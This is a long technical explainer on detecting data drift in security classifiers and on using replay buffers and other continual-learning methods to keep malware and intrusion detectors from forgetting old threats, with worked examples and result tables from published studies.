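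OWAD first replaces each score with the share of old normal samples that scored lower. If a log entry scores higher than 80% of them, its calibrated score is 0.8. This amounts to the equal-frequency binning described earlier, and it spreads out raw scores that cluster in a narrow range, such as 0.9 to 1.0.

OWAD then computes the KL divergence between the old and new histograms and compares it with the values it gets after shuffling old and new samples together. In two experiments with a known shift, this gave p-values of 0.00. Without calibration, they were 0.13 and 0.06, so the test missed both shifts at the usual 5% level.

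After an alarm, OWAD searches for a mixture of old and new samples that reproduces the new histogram. It favours old samples, which analysts have already checked, and adds new ones only where the old ones aren't enough. Analysts label those new samples, and OWAD updates the detector on the normal ones. A window-level test can therefore also select samples for analysts to label, but these represent the overall change and may leave out a single unusual input.

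Han and colleagues tested OWAD on Kyoto University network traffic from 2006 to 2015, 214 days of supercomputer logs and 58 days of login records. On the supercomputer logs, with labels for at most 30% of new samples, OWAD raised F1 from 0.74 to 0.82 at the first update. Retraining on samples selected with Transcendent gave an F1 of 0.76. That retraining cut false alarms about as much as OWAD did, but it increased missed anomalies from 135 to 552, while OWAD reduced them to 120. Han and colleagues had to adapt Transcendent for detectors that learn only from normal data, so the comparison doesn't test Transcendent in its original use.

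OWAD was also run for 18 weeks, from October 2021 to February 2022, on logs from a Chinese power company. The table gives false alarms on three devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after update in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

A system update had changed the order in which services started on device C, and the number of users and the use of file transfers had changed on device B. OWAD found no significant shift on device A, even though false alarms there had risen more than fivefold. Those false alarms probably made up too small a share of all log entries to move the histogram. Nobody knew which real attacks the logs contained, so the trial can't show whether updating the detector made it miss more of them.

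### Changes in how the classifier decides

Another kind of detector monitors which features influence the classifier's verdicts. *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026) measures this influence on batches of 1,000 unlabeled network records. One of its two methods shuffles a feature's values across the batch and counts how many verdicts change. If shuffling the number of bytes sent changes 200 of 1,000 verdicts, that feature has an importance of 0.2.

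The detector compares the importance I of each feature in the current batch with its importance in a reference batch:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{f\in U}\frac{|I_{\text{new}}(f)-I_{\text{ref}}(f)|}{\max\left(|I_{\text{new}}(f)|,\,|I_{\text{ref}}(f)|\right)}$$

The set U contains every feature that ranks among the most important in either batch. A feature whose importance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 contributes 0.5 before averaging. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on recent values of δ determines when to raise the alarm.

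Unlike a KL monitor on raw features, this method raises no alarm when a feature that the classifier ignores becomes more common in harmless traffic. But it misses attacks that differ only in ignored features. Like any monitor without labels, it also misses pure concept drift.

Drago and colleagues tested the detector on NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of a 1999 intrusion dataset. They interleaved its training and test sets to create one abrupt shift and a later return to the original traffic. Their system detected both changes and requested only 5.4% of the labels, all in short periods after the changes. Its accuracy was 93.3% with one learning method and 96.6% with another, compared with 97.8% and 98.9% for systems that used every label. Its error rate was thus about three times as high with either method. The test covered only two abrupt changes in old data, so it is weak evidence that the detector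 would find gradual drift.

The method in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) learns decision rules for original and evolved malware and measures how much the rules differ. This makes the comparison easier to read, since an analyst can see, for instance, that a condition on file size has disappeared from the rules for a family.

### Choosing between a KL monitor and a per-sample detector

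A KL monitor on classifier scores needs little computation and no access to the model's internals, so it also works for a classifier rented from a vendor. The alternatives rarely need too much computation to be practical, though. In tests by Han and colleagues, OWAD took 116 seconds to detect a shift and adapt to it for 100,000 samples, while CADE took 975 seconds and Transcendent took 1,449. Storage can be a bigger obstacle, since some per-sample methods must keep training data wherever the classifier runs.

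The KL monitor is also the better choice when the inputs are familiar but their proportions change. If known phishing messages rise from 1% to 3% of email, each one still resembles the training data, so a per-sample detector is unlikely to flag it. The histogram shows the rise, but not whether accuracy has fallen. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) compared two measures of distance from the training data with the monthly F1 of three classifiers on two Android datasets. F1 followed the distances more consistently on the dataset with smaller shifts.

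Per-sample detectors suit rare, unfamiliar attacks and teams that have to decide which files to label. Their value depends on which files they rank highest. Suppose 10,000 files arrive in a day, ten of them from a new family, and a detector flags all ten along with 5% of the rest. Only about one in 51 flagged files is from the new family, so a team that can review 80 files a day will see one or two of the ten unless the detector ranks them near the top. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) model this situation by sending a fixed number of the most drifted files to analysts, so an attacker has to fool the drift detector as well as the classifier.

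An operator who already computes conformal p-values can use them for a window-level alarm with almost no extra computation. Without drift, about 5% of credibilities fall below 0.05. If 7% do in a window of 1,000 independent inputs, the excess is about 2.9 standard errors, and the inputs below 0.05 are the first to label. Barbero and colleagues also treat a rising rejection rate as a warning that the classifier is deteriorating. The alarm misses attacks that the classifier confidently labels benign, so the random audits are still necessary.

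## How does a replay buffer keep a classifier from forgetting old threats?

After analysts label the files that a drift detector ranked highest, engineers can update the classifier on them. Training a neural network on the new files alone makes it forget what it learned from older files, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is dangerous because attackers can reuse old malware. Park, Ji and colleagues (2025) warn in *MalCL* that old malware becomes more likely to evade an updated detector as more time passes since the detector's original training. Mixing examples from a replay buffer into each update reduces this forgetting.

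### Why training on new data erases old decisions

A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training software computes the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the batch contains only new data, the loss doesn't measure errors on old attacks, so a step can make the network misclassify attacks it used to detect.

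Let g_new and g_old be the gradients of the loss on new and old data, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A step on new data alone changes the old loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) calls a negative dot product between the gradients of old and new examples "interference" and a positive one "synergy". Interference occurs when old and new examples change the same weights in opposite directions, so training on the new examples raises the loss on the old ones.

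A tiny classifier might check whether an app sends text messages, hides its icon, or backs up contacts. It gives these three features weights of 1, 1 and 0, adds the weights of those present, and uses the logistic function to turn the sum into a probability of malware. An old trojan sends text messages and hides its icon, so its sum is 2 and its probability is 88%. A new, harmless messaging app sends text messages and backs up contacts, so its sum is 1 and its probability is 73%, which is a false alarm.

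Training on the harmless app lowers the weights of both its features, including the text-message weight that the trojan's score also depends on. The dot product of the two gradients is −0.087, so with a learning rate of 1 the formula predicts that the trojan's loss will rise by 0.087. The actual rise is 0.121, because the formula is accurate only for small steps. After ten steps, the app's probability has fallen to 5% and the trojan's to 50%, although the trojan's correct label never changed.

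Decision-tree models such as LightGBM have no shared weights to adjust in this way. Engineers usually rebuild them from stored data, so the replay buffer is the old part of the training set.

### The replay loss and one update step

Replay adds the missing term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{buffer}}$$

The weight λ sets how much the old examples count. *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) describes the standard version, in which λ is 1, and notes that if the buffer held all past data, replay would be equivalent to training on all the data together.

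In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) carry out each update as follows:

1. Take ten new labelled examples from the stream.
2. Draw ten examples at random from the buffer.
3. Compute the average gradient over all 20.
4. Move the weights one step against that gradient.
5. Decide which of the new examples to store and which old ones they overwrite.

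The table applies this to the tiny classifier, with the trojan in the buffer, λ = 1 and a learning rate of 1. Each cell gives the probability of malware.

| Training | Old trojan | New harmless app |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 88% | 73% |
| One step, new app only | 78% | 39% |
| One step, with replay | 82% | 42% |
| Ten steps, new app only | 50% | 5% |
| Ten steps, with replay | 92% | 9% |

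The replay gradient starts small because the classifier is nearly right about the trojan, and it grows as the trojan's probability falls. After ten steps with replay, the classifier relies on the features that distinguish the two apps. The weight for a hidden icon has risen to 2.4, the weight for contact backups has fallen to −2.4, and the text-message weight is almost zero.

The right λ depends on how much the classifier has to remember. In *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, Chrysakis and Moens (2020) give the new data a weight of one divided by the number of classes seen so far, and give the rest of the weight to the buffer. With 50 malware families, the buffer would get 98% of the weight. Weighting the new data and the buffer equally did consistently worse in their tests. *Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling* (2025) instead weights a buffer of recent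 data by 1 − β and a buffer of older data by β.

Some systems merge the buffer with the new data and draw batches from the combined pool, as Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) do in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*. The share of old examples in each batch then depends on the sizes of the two sets. With 1,000 stored examples and 10,000 new ones, a batch of 256 contains only about 23 old examples, which may be too few.

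A network trained repeatedly on a small buffer could memorise it. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with ten stored images, one per digit. Training on those ten alone cut accuracy on the original task from 85% to 40%. When the network trained on a new task with rotated digits, including the ten images gave better accuracy on the original task than leaving them out. The new data therefore limited the harm from memorisation, but only when the tasks were compatible. When the rotation made an upside-down 2 look like a 5, accuracy fell to 30%. Stored examples whose labels conflict with current ones could do similar damage in a security classifier, so operators need a way to remove outdated examples.

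### Reservoir sampling

A buffer has a fixed size M, so the software must keep deciding what to discard. The simplest design is a ring buffer, which *Online Continual Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes as overwriting the oldest entries first. With 1,000 slots and 10,000 events an hour, it would hold only the last six minutes. Reservoir sampling instead keeps a uniform random sample of the whole stream without knowing its length in advance:

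1. Store the first M events.
2. For each later event, number n, draw a random whole number from 1 to n.
3. If the number is at most M, overwrite the slot with that number. Otherwise, discard the event.

After n events, each of them is in the buffer with probability M/n. This is true when n = M, because the buffer then holds everything. Suppose it is true after n − 1 events. Event n enters with probability M/n, since M of the n possible numbers correspond to slots. It overwrites any particular slot with probability 1/n, so a stored event survives with probability (n − 1)/n. An earlier event's chance of being in the buffer is therefore

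$$\frac{M}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{M}{n}$$

In a buffer with 1,000 slots, the first event is certain to enter and has a 0.1% chance of still being there after the millionth event. Event 500,000 has a 0.2% chance of entering and, if it enters, a 50% chance of lasting that long, so its overall chance is also 0.1%.

Reservoir sampling gives every event the same chance of being kept, which is a weakness when attacks are rare. If a malware family appeared 100 times among one million events, a buffer of 1,000 events holds 0.1 examples of it on average and has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of holding none. Replay can't protect a family that isn't in the buffer unless it resembles families that are. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) raises the same objection to reservoir sampling for rare groups in general.

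### Balancing the buffer

If the same 1,000 slots are balanced over 50 families, each family gets up to 20, including the one seen only 100 times. Chrysakis and Moens's class-balancing reservoir sampling does this. It stores every example until the buffer is full. After that, a new example from a class that has never been the largest in the buffer replaces a random example from the class that is currently the largest. A new example from any other class can only replace a random stored example of its own class, with probability m/n, where m is the number of examples of that class in the buffer and n is the number seen so far. This keeps a uniform sample within each class. The buffer also keeps every example of any class that has fewer than its equal share, here 20.

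Chrysakis and Moens compared the methods on image streams in which some classes were 100 times as common as others. With 1,000 slots on CIFAR-100, a set of 100 image classes, balancing gave 40.2% accuracy, compared with 28.1% for ordinary reservoir sampling. The advantage shrinks as the buffer grows. With 5,000 slots on Fashion-MNIST, a set of ten kinds of clothing, it was about two points.

When all classes are equally common, balancing the buffer by class helps only if the buffer is tiny. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100. With room for one example per class, a separate ring buffer for each class gave 56.2% accuracy and reservoir sampling gave 53.1%. With room for 13 per class, reservoir sampling did better, 68.5% to 64.3%. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest starting with reservoir sampling and switching to a balanced buffer once any class has only one example left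 in the buffer.

Balancing the buffer across malware families requires family labels. Suppose analysts only label files as benign or malicious, and 10% of the million events are malware. The 100,000 malware files then share 500 slots, so the family seen 100 times has an average of 0.5 examples in the buffer and a 61% chance of having none.

Treating benign software as one more class alongside 50 families creates the opposite problem. Benign software would get about 20 slots, although it is the most common and probably the most varied class, and false alarms could rise. Reserving half the buffer for benign examples would leave ten slots for each family. *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data with Kullback-Leibler-loss based replay buffer updates* offers a more flexible rule, which replaces examples to keep the KL divergence between a target class mix and the buffer's mix small. One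 parameter moves the target from the stream's own mix to a uniform one, or further, to one that favours rare classes. The best setting varied with the dataset, so an operator would have to tune it.

### Which examples of a family to keep

Herding fills a family's 20 slots one at a time, choosing each example so that the average of the chosen ones stays close to the family's average in the network's internal features. Suppose four samples have the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 on one feature, for an average of 4. Herding first picks 3, then 2, which brings the average of its picks to 2.5, and then 10, which brings it to 5. A simpler rule that keeps the samples nearest the average would pick 3, 2 and 1 and lose the unusual variant. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues tested that simpler rule and a k-means version that stores the samples nearest to several cluster centres. With one example per class on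 CIFAR-100, both scored within half a point of keeping the latest example.

Near-identical variants from one malware campaign can waste a family's slots in the buffer. *D-CBRS* (2022) criticises class-balancing reservoirs for treating every example of a class as equally informative, and adds diversity within the class. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* measures diversity by gradients, favouring examples whose gradients differ from those of stored examples. In the comparison by Chrysakis and Moens, this method beat reservoir sampling on three of four datasets but lost on CIFAR-100, 23.0% to 28.1%. It also took about ten times as long and needed extra storage equal to 8 to 36 times the buffer. Removing duplicates before storage gives some of the same benefit with much less time and storage.

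The software can also choose which stored examples to replay. In *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019) make a trial update on the new batch, compute how much it raises the loss of each of 50 randomly drawn stored examples, discard the update, and replay the ten with the largest increases. In the tiny classifier, the trial update would raise the trojan's loss from 0.13 to 0.25, so the method would choose the trojan ahead of an old app that shares no features with the new one. On the digit benchmarks, the method reduced forgetting compared with random replay. It requires one extra gradient computation, plus two loss evaluations per candidate, and it can't retrieve a family that is no longer in the buffer.

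### Storing outputs or generating examples

A label records only the right answer, while the classifier's output also shows which alternatives it considered plausible. Dark Experience Replay, from Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, stores each example x together with the network's raw outputs z, the numbers it computes before converting them to probabilities. Later updates penalise any departure from those outputs:

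$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\text{buffer}}\left[\lVert z-h(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here h(x) is the current network's raw output. Buzzega and colleagues start from the KL divergence between the old and current probabilities and replace it with the squared distance because converting outputs to probabilities loses information.

Suppose the old network gave a file a 70% probability of family A, 25% of B and 5% of C, and an update swaps the probabilities of B and C. If A is the correct label, the ordinary loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is 0.32 nats. Replaying the old outputs would therefore penalize the change and preserve what the network had learned about the file's resemblance to family B.

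Stored outputs also preserve old mistakes. If the network gave a trojan a 1% probability of being malware, replaying that output teaches the updated network to repeat the error. An extended version, DER++, adds the ordinary loss on the stored labels, which helps correct such mistakes. Security teams that store outputs should store labels too, since these take almost no additional space.

Generative replay stores a model that produces artificial examples instead of storing real ones. MalCL trains a generator to produce malware feature vectors and a second network, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. A family classifier then processes the generated vectors, and one version of the selection step keeps those whose internal features in the classifier are closest to each family's average. The next update trains the classifier on a mix of the selected vectors and new malware.

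A vendor that may not keep customers' files could still replay generated examples, but the generator may underrepresent some malware families. Park and colleagues therefore select a fixed number of generated vectors per family, but this doesn't help if the generator produces no good ones for a family. The generator also needs training on each new batch and can forget earlier ones. Aljundi and colleagues found generators difficult to train continually on complex images and instead stored compressed versions of real examples. Generated data doesn't guarantee privacy either, because generators can reproduce some of their training examples.

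### Regularisation and full retraining

Regularisation protects old decisions without storing any old inputs. Its best-known form, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i^old is its value before the update, and μ is the strength of the penalty. The weight's importance, F_i, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct label on old data. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues show in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) that, ignoring μ, the penalty approximates the KL divergence between the classifier's old and new output distributions. The approximation holds only for small changes in the weights, so it becomes unreliable as updates accumulate.

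In the tiny classifier, the text-message and icon weights each have an importance of 0.014 for the trojan, and the contacts weight has an importance of zero. With EWC, the classifier would therefore learn the new app mainly through the contacts weight, which is the right solution. But if the classifier had given the trojan a 99% probability, the importance would be only 0.0001, and the same μ would protect the text-message weight far less. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues identify these near-zero gradients as a cause of forgetting.

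Replay with one stored example per class did better than elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in tests by Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, average forgetting was 13 points with replay and 27 with either EWC or no protection. Training took 116 seconds with replay, 159 with EWC and 87 with no protection. Ariffin and colleagues also found that EWC did far worse than replay on network traffic.

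The table compares the costs for an Android detector with one million weights and the 4,561 yes-or-no features of Haque and colleagues.

| Method | Storage | Computing | Old inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 1,000 apps | 0.6 MB | Batches twice as large | A few |
| EWC | 8 MB | Penalty at each step, plus a pass over the data to measure importance | None |
| Full retraining on a million apps | 570 MB | All past data at every update | All |

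Feature storage is therefore not a serious obstacle to full retraining at this scale. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call full retraining impractical for antivirus vendors and cite 450,000 new malware samples a day. Even at that rate, a year of such feature vectors would take only about 94 GB, though the original files would take far more.

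Saving compute is a stronger argument for replay. If equal amounts of data arrive each month for two years and each update makes one pass over its training data, monthly retraining on everything processes 300 months' worth of data in total, while replay with doubled batches processes about 48. Full retraining may still be practical for a smaller team, and it is a useful baseline for judging updates that use less compute.

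Privacy matters most for jailbreak filters, whose buffers may contain users' prompts. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) doesn't store those prompts, but the classifier's weights may still reveal something about its training data.

Gradient projection, another alternative, removes from each update the part that would change the loss on old examples. In the tiny classifier, one projected step leaves the trojan at 88% and lowers the harmless app from 73% to 48%. But each stored gradient is as large as the network, so storing 200 of them for a network with a million weights takes 800 MB. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) instead trains the network so that gradients from different examples point in similar directions. This can be very slow. On one image benchmark, Buzzega and colleagues needed about 300 hours for it, compared with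 2.5 hours for Dark Experience Replay.

### Measuring forgetting

Let a_{l,j} be the accuracy on task j, for instance one month's malware families, after update l. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues define forgetting after update k as the drop from the best earlier accuracy:

$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}$$

If accuracy on the first task is 70%, 80%, 60% and 50% after four successive updates, forgetting is 30 points, the drop from the 80% peak to the final 50%. Comparing the last figure with the first would give only 20 points because it leaves out the improvement after the second update. Average forgetting is the mean of the drop from the peak over all earlier tasks.

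A classifier that never changes forgets nothing, so evaluations also need to measure intransigence, the failure to learn new classes:

$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}$$

Here a*_k is the accuracy on task k of a model trained on all the data together. If that model recognises 95% of a new family's samples and the updated classifier recognises 80%, intransigence is 15 points. Protecting old decisions more strongly usually reduces forgetting but increases intransigence. For a malware detector, both measures are more informative when a is the detection rate for each family at a fixed false positive rate, because overall accuracy mostly reflects performance on benign files.

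Average forgetting can still hide lost detections. Suppose that, out of 1,000 old malware samples, an updated detector misses 40 it used to catch and catches 40 it used to miss. Average forgetting is zero, but 40 known threats now get through. Ghiani and colleagues call such losses negative flips and found them in up to 3–6% of malware after updates. Engineers can find them before release by running the old and new versions on the same malware archive and comparing the verdicts file by file.

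## How well does replay work on malware and network traffic?

Most of the replay results so far come from image benchmarks. On malware and network traffic, the same methods range from nearly perfect to worse than no protection against forgetting. Much of this variation comes from what the classifier has to remember in each experiment.

### Eleven methods on malware

In *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*, Rahman, Wright and Coull (2022) ran an early broad comparison of 11 continual-learning methods, training a neural network with each on two datasets. They used 4,525 Android malware samples from 18 families in Drebin. They also used EMBER's 2018 release, which holds feature vectors for a million Windows files, taking a year of benign and malicious files and, for a separate test, the 100 largest malware families.

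In the monthly test, the network separates malware from benign files and trains on each month of 2018 in turn. In the new-family test, it classifies malware by family, and each update adds two new families on Drebin or five on EMBER. The table gives accuracy averaged over all training rounds. Full retraining means that the network retrains in every round on all the data collected so far.

| Method | New families, Drebin | New families, EMBER | Monthly, EMBER |
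|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45.3% | 26.6% | 93.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 46.3% | 8.4% | 92.8% |
| Generative replay | 55.1% | 26.9% | 93.2% |
| Experience replay | 55.2% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| iCaRL | 96.2% | 62.8% | not tested |
| Full retraining | 99.0% | 87.7% | 95.9% |

Only iCaRL came anywhere near the accuracy of full retraining on new families. It fills its buffer by herding and assigns each new sample to the family whose stored examples have the nearest average in the network's internal features. Average accuracy across rounds overstates how well the weaker methods work, because it includes the first round, when the network has nothing to forget. On EMBER's families, accuracy fell as low as 9% without protection against forgetting and 46% with iCaRL, but never below 85% with full retraining.

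Plain replay did well only in an easier test, where the network was given the small group of families each sample came from and had to choose among them. A deployed classifier rarely has this information. In this test, replay reached 99.6% on Drebin and 94.0% on EMBER.

Rahman, Wright and Coull suggest that image benchmarks are too easy a test. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image benchmark, form fairly distinct clusters of similar size, while the malware families in EMBER overlap and differ greatly in size. Malware features also constrain one another, since a file's headers, sections and imports must fit together for it to run. This may be why generated samples and weight penalties worked so poorly. Image researchers also often simulate drift by shuffling the pixels of every image identically, which doesn't resemble how software changes from month to month. These explanations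 are plausible, but the experiments don't distinguish between them.

Results were more encouraging in a second experiment in the same paper, where each monthly update included a random sample of all the older files. Accuracy was 93.0% with no old files, 93.9% with 1% of them, 95.0% with 20% and 96.4% with all of them. Replaying 20% gave about 60% of the accuracy gain from full retraining in half the training time.

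### Choosing varied samples with MADAR

A random sample can miss small families and unusual variants. In *MADAR*, Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) report that EMBER contains 913 malware families in January 2018, and that only 551 of them appear again in February, alongside 425 new ones. They also show that many large families split into several separate clusters, so samples near a family's average don't represent the whole family.

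The replay method MADAR picks half of each family's replay samples from its typical members and half from its unusual ones. It finds the unusual ones with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and marks the 10% of each family that end up alone after the fewest splits. If a family has 1,000 stored samples and a replay budget of 20, MADAR takes ten of the 100 unusual samples and ten of the other 900, so an unusual sample is nine times as likely to be replayed as a typical one.

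MADAR can divide its malware budget among families in proportion to their size or equally. With a budget of 1,000 samples and 100 families, a family that makes up 20% of the malware gets 200 samples under the proportional split and 10 under the equal split. The proportional split worked better for telling malware from benign files, and the equal split for naming families. The table compares MADAR, using the better split for each test, with random replay of the same number of old samples.

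| Test | Old samples replayed | No replay | Random | MADAR | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, monthly | 1,000 | 93.1% | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| | 200,000 | 93.1% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Android, yearly | 1,000 | 94.4% | 95.3% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| | 50,000 | 94.4% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| Windows, new families | 100 | 26.5% | 51.9% | 66.4% | 86.5% |
| | 1,000 | 26.5% | 75.4% | 79.4% | 86.5% |
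| | 20,000 | 26.5% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| Android, new families | 1,000 | 26.4% | 70.2% | 76.2% | 94.2% |
| | 20,000 | 26.4% | 89.1% | 91.5% | 94.2% |

Careful selection of replay samples helps most when the budget is small and the classifier has to sort malware into families. It hardly matters for detecting malware, where MADAR leads random replay by at most 0.6 points. On the Android data, random replay is slightly ahead at budgets of 100,000 samples or more. A team that only needs to separate malware from benign files could start with random replay and lose very little.

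MADAR saves training time but not storage, because it selects replay samples from a pool that keeps every past sample. The training savings are also smaller than the reported figures suggest. Rahman, Coull and colleagues compare 50,000 training samples on the Android data with 680,000 for full retraining, but the 50,000 includes only replayed apps, and each update also trains on all the apps from the new year.

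Their results cast doubt on the low scores for experience replay in both papers. With 20,000 stored samples from EMBER's families, experience replay scored 28.2%, while random replay of equally many samples scored 84.6%, although both methods train on a mix of old and new samples. In the monthly test, experience replay got worse as its buffer grew, from 80.6% with 1,000 samples to 70.0% with 400,000. On the yearly Android data it stayed below 50%, while labeling every app benign would have scored about 89%, the share of benign apps in the data. More old data shouldn't make a network forget more, so the most likely explanation is a problem in the implementation or settings. The 2022 results are therefore weak evidence against replay itself.

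### Generated malware instead of stored malware

Park and colleagues tested MalCL, their generative replay method, on the same 100 EMBER families. They started with 50 families chosen at random and added five per update. MalCL averaged 54.5% accuracy, compared with 27.5% without replay and roughly 27% with two generators designed for images. It closed less than half the gap between no replay and full retraining, which reached 88.7%.

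Part of MalCL's lead over the no-replay baseline may come from preprocessing. Park and colleagues recomputed the baseline's feature scaling from scratch at every update, whereas they adjusted MalCL's gradually. Recomputing the scaling changes the values the network receives for old samples.

Random replay of 100 real samples scored 51.9% on the same families, and 500 real samples scored 70.3%. The comparison is rough because the networks differed, but it suggests that MalCL's generator is only slightly more useful than 100 stored feature vectors. Generated replay makes sense mainly where privacy rules forbid storing even that many.

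MalCL reached 74% accuracy when the 50 largest malware families came first, compared with 54.5% when families came in random order. The largest families average 5,397 samples each and the rest average 670, so the first round held about 89% of the training data, and later updates had little data to overwrite what the model had learned. Operators can't choose the order in which malware families appear, so 54.5% is the fairer figure.

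### New attacks in network traffic

Replay looks far stronger in Ariffin and colleagues' network experiment. They used 1,138,612 flows (records of single connections) from CICIDS2017, a public benchmark with benign traffic and, in their version, seven kinds of attack. A transformer learned the eight classes in four rounds of two. The first version of the test included benign traffic only in the first round, and the second included it in every round.

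The table gives results on all eight classes after the last round. Macro-F1 is the average of the per-class F1 scores, so a rare attack counts as much as benign traffic. Learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the updated network to reproduce the old network's outputs on new data. The replay rows give the share of each class's training flows kept in the buffer.

| Method | Accuracy, benign in first round only | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, benign in every round | Macro-F1 |
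|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.52% | 0.001 | 77.07% | 0.354 |
| EWC | 3.24% | 0.035 | 77.02% | 0.349 |
| LwF | 6.99% | 0.123 | 78.27% | 0.583 |
| iCaRL | 87.70% | 0.545 | 94.69% | 0.724 |
| Replay, 1% | 99.49% | 0.935 | 99.80% | 0.964 |
| Replay, 10% | 99.94% | 0.995 | 99.89% | 0.996 |
| Full retraining | 99.97% | 0.998 | 99.55% | 0.980 |

The fine-tuned model's 0.52% accuracy equals the share of test flows that belong to the last round's two attacks. The model classified those flows correctly and got everything else wrong, including all benign traffic. This extreme result comes from an unrealistic test, since a real network carries benign traffic every day.

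When every round includes benign flows, each update also trains the network to separate benign traffic from the new attack. Fine-tuning then reaches 77% accuracy, but benign traffic and the last two attacks make up 77.1% of the test set, so the network had still forgotten almost all of the five earlier attacks. This forgetting shows up in macro-F1 but not in accuracy. Ariffin and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other network designs and found the same pattern. Including benign traffic in every round raised the average accuracy of fine-tuning from 3% to 77% but improved replay by only about one point, because the replay buffer already contained benign flows.

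The comparison with iCaRL is uneven because iCaRL stored 2,000 flows, while replay stored about 68,000 with a 10% buffer and about 6,800 with a 1% buffer. Replay would probably still outperform iCaRL with equal buffers, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

Small differences in the table mean little because each result comes from a single random seed. Full retraining uses all the data at once, so it should score about the same in both versions of the test, but its accuracy differs by 0.42 points. The differences between the 1% and 10% buffers are about as large. Macro-F1 is also unstable because the test set contains only two flows of the Heartbleed attack. Missing one of them lowers that attack's F1 from 1 to 0.67 and the macro-F1 by 0.04.

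The experiment measures forgetting but hardly any drift. Each attack appears in one round and never changes afterwards, and a random split puts flows from the same attacks into both the training and the test data. The experiment also assumes that every label is correct, although other researchers have reported mislabelled flows in CICIDS2017. It doesn't test what happens if an attacker tampers with the buffer. The 99.94% is therefore an upper limit on what replay could achieve on live traffic.

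A buffer that keeps 10% of every class also does little for the rarest attacks. Heartbleed has seven training flows, so 10% is less than one flow. *Augmented Memory Replay-based Continual Learning Approaches for Network Intrusion Detection* (Amalapuram, Tamma and Channappayya, 2023) addresses this with ECBRS, which extends class-balancing reservoir sampling to severe imbalance. The paper also uses fewer trial updates to find the stored examples that an update would harm most, which cuts training time by 12–40%. Its tests include AnoShift, a benchmark of traffic that changes over several years, which is closer to real drift than a sequence of staged attacks.

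### Malware that an update stops detecting

Ghiani and colleagues use the term security regression for the negative flips that average forgetting can hide. Let NFR be the share of samples that an update flips from right to wrong, and PFR the share that it flips from wrong to right. If the old version was the best so far, then

$$\text{forgetting} = \mathrm{NFR} - \mathrm{PFR}$$

Forgetting is negative whenever the gains outnumber the losses, so an update can raise average accuracy and still let known malware through.

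To reduce these losses, Ghiani and colleagues add a penalty from image recognition called positive-congruent training:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\sum_i \left[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbb{1}(\text{old version correct on } x_i)\right]\tfrac12\lVert f(x_i)-f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Here f and f_old are the outputs of the new and old versions, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the old version classified the sample correctly and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the penalty weights a change in output by 1.5 where the old version was right and by 1 where it was wrong. It therefore also penalizes the new version for correcting the old version's mistakes.

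The detectors were updated every three months on two sets of Android apps, ELSA (2017–2019) and TESSERACT (2014–2018), and tested after each update on held-out apps from all periods up to that point. In the ELSA rows marked CNN, the detector is a deeper network that reads the apps' instruction codes.

| Data | Training | Malware caught | Negative flips among malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | New data only | 84.0% | 3.17% |
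| | New data, with penalty | 83.7% | 1.05% |
| | All data so far | 87.1% | 1.16% |
| TESSERACT | New data only | 84.9% | 2.92% |
| | New data, with penalty | 81.3% | 1.75% |
| | All data so far | 92.3% | 0.54% |
| ELSA, CNN | New data only | 76.3% | 7.08% |
| | New data, with penalty | 63.9% | 3.35% |
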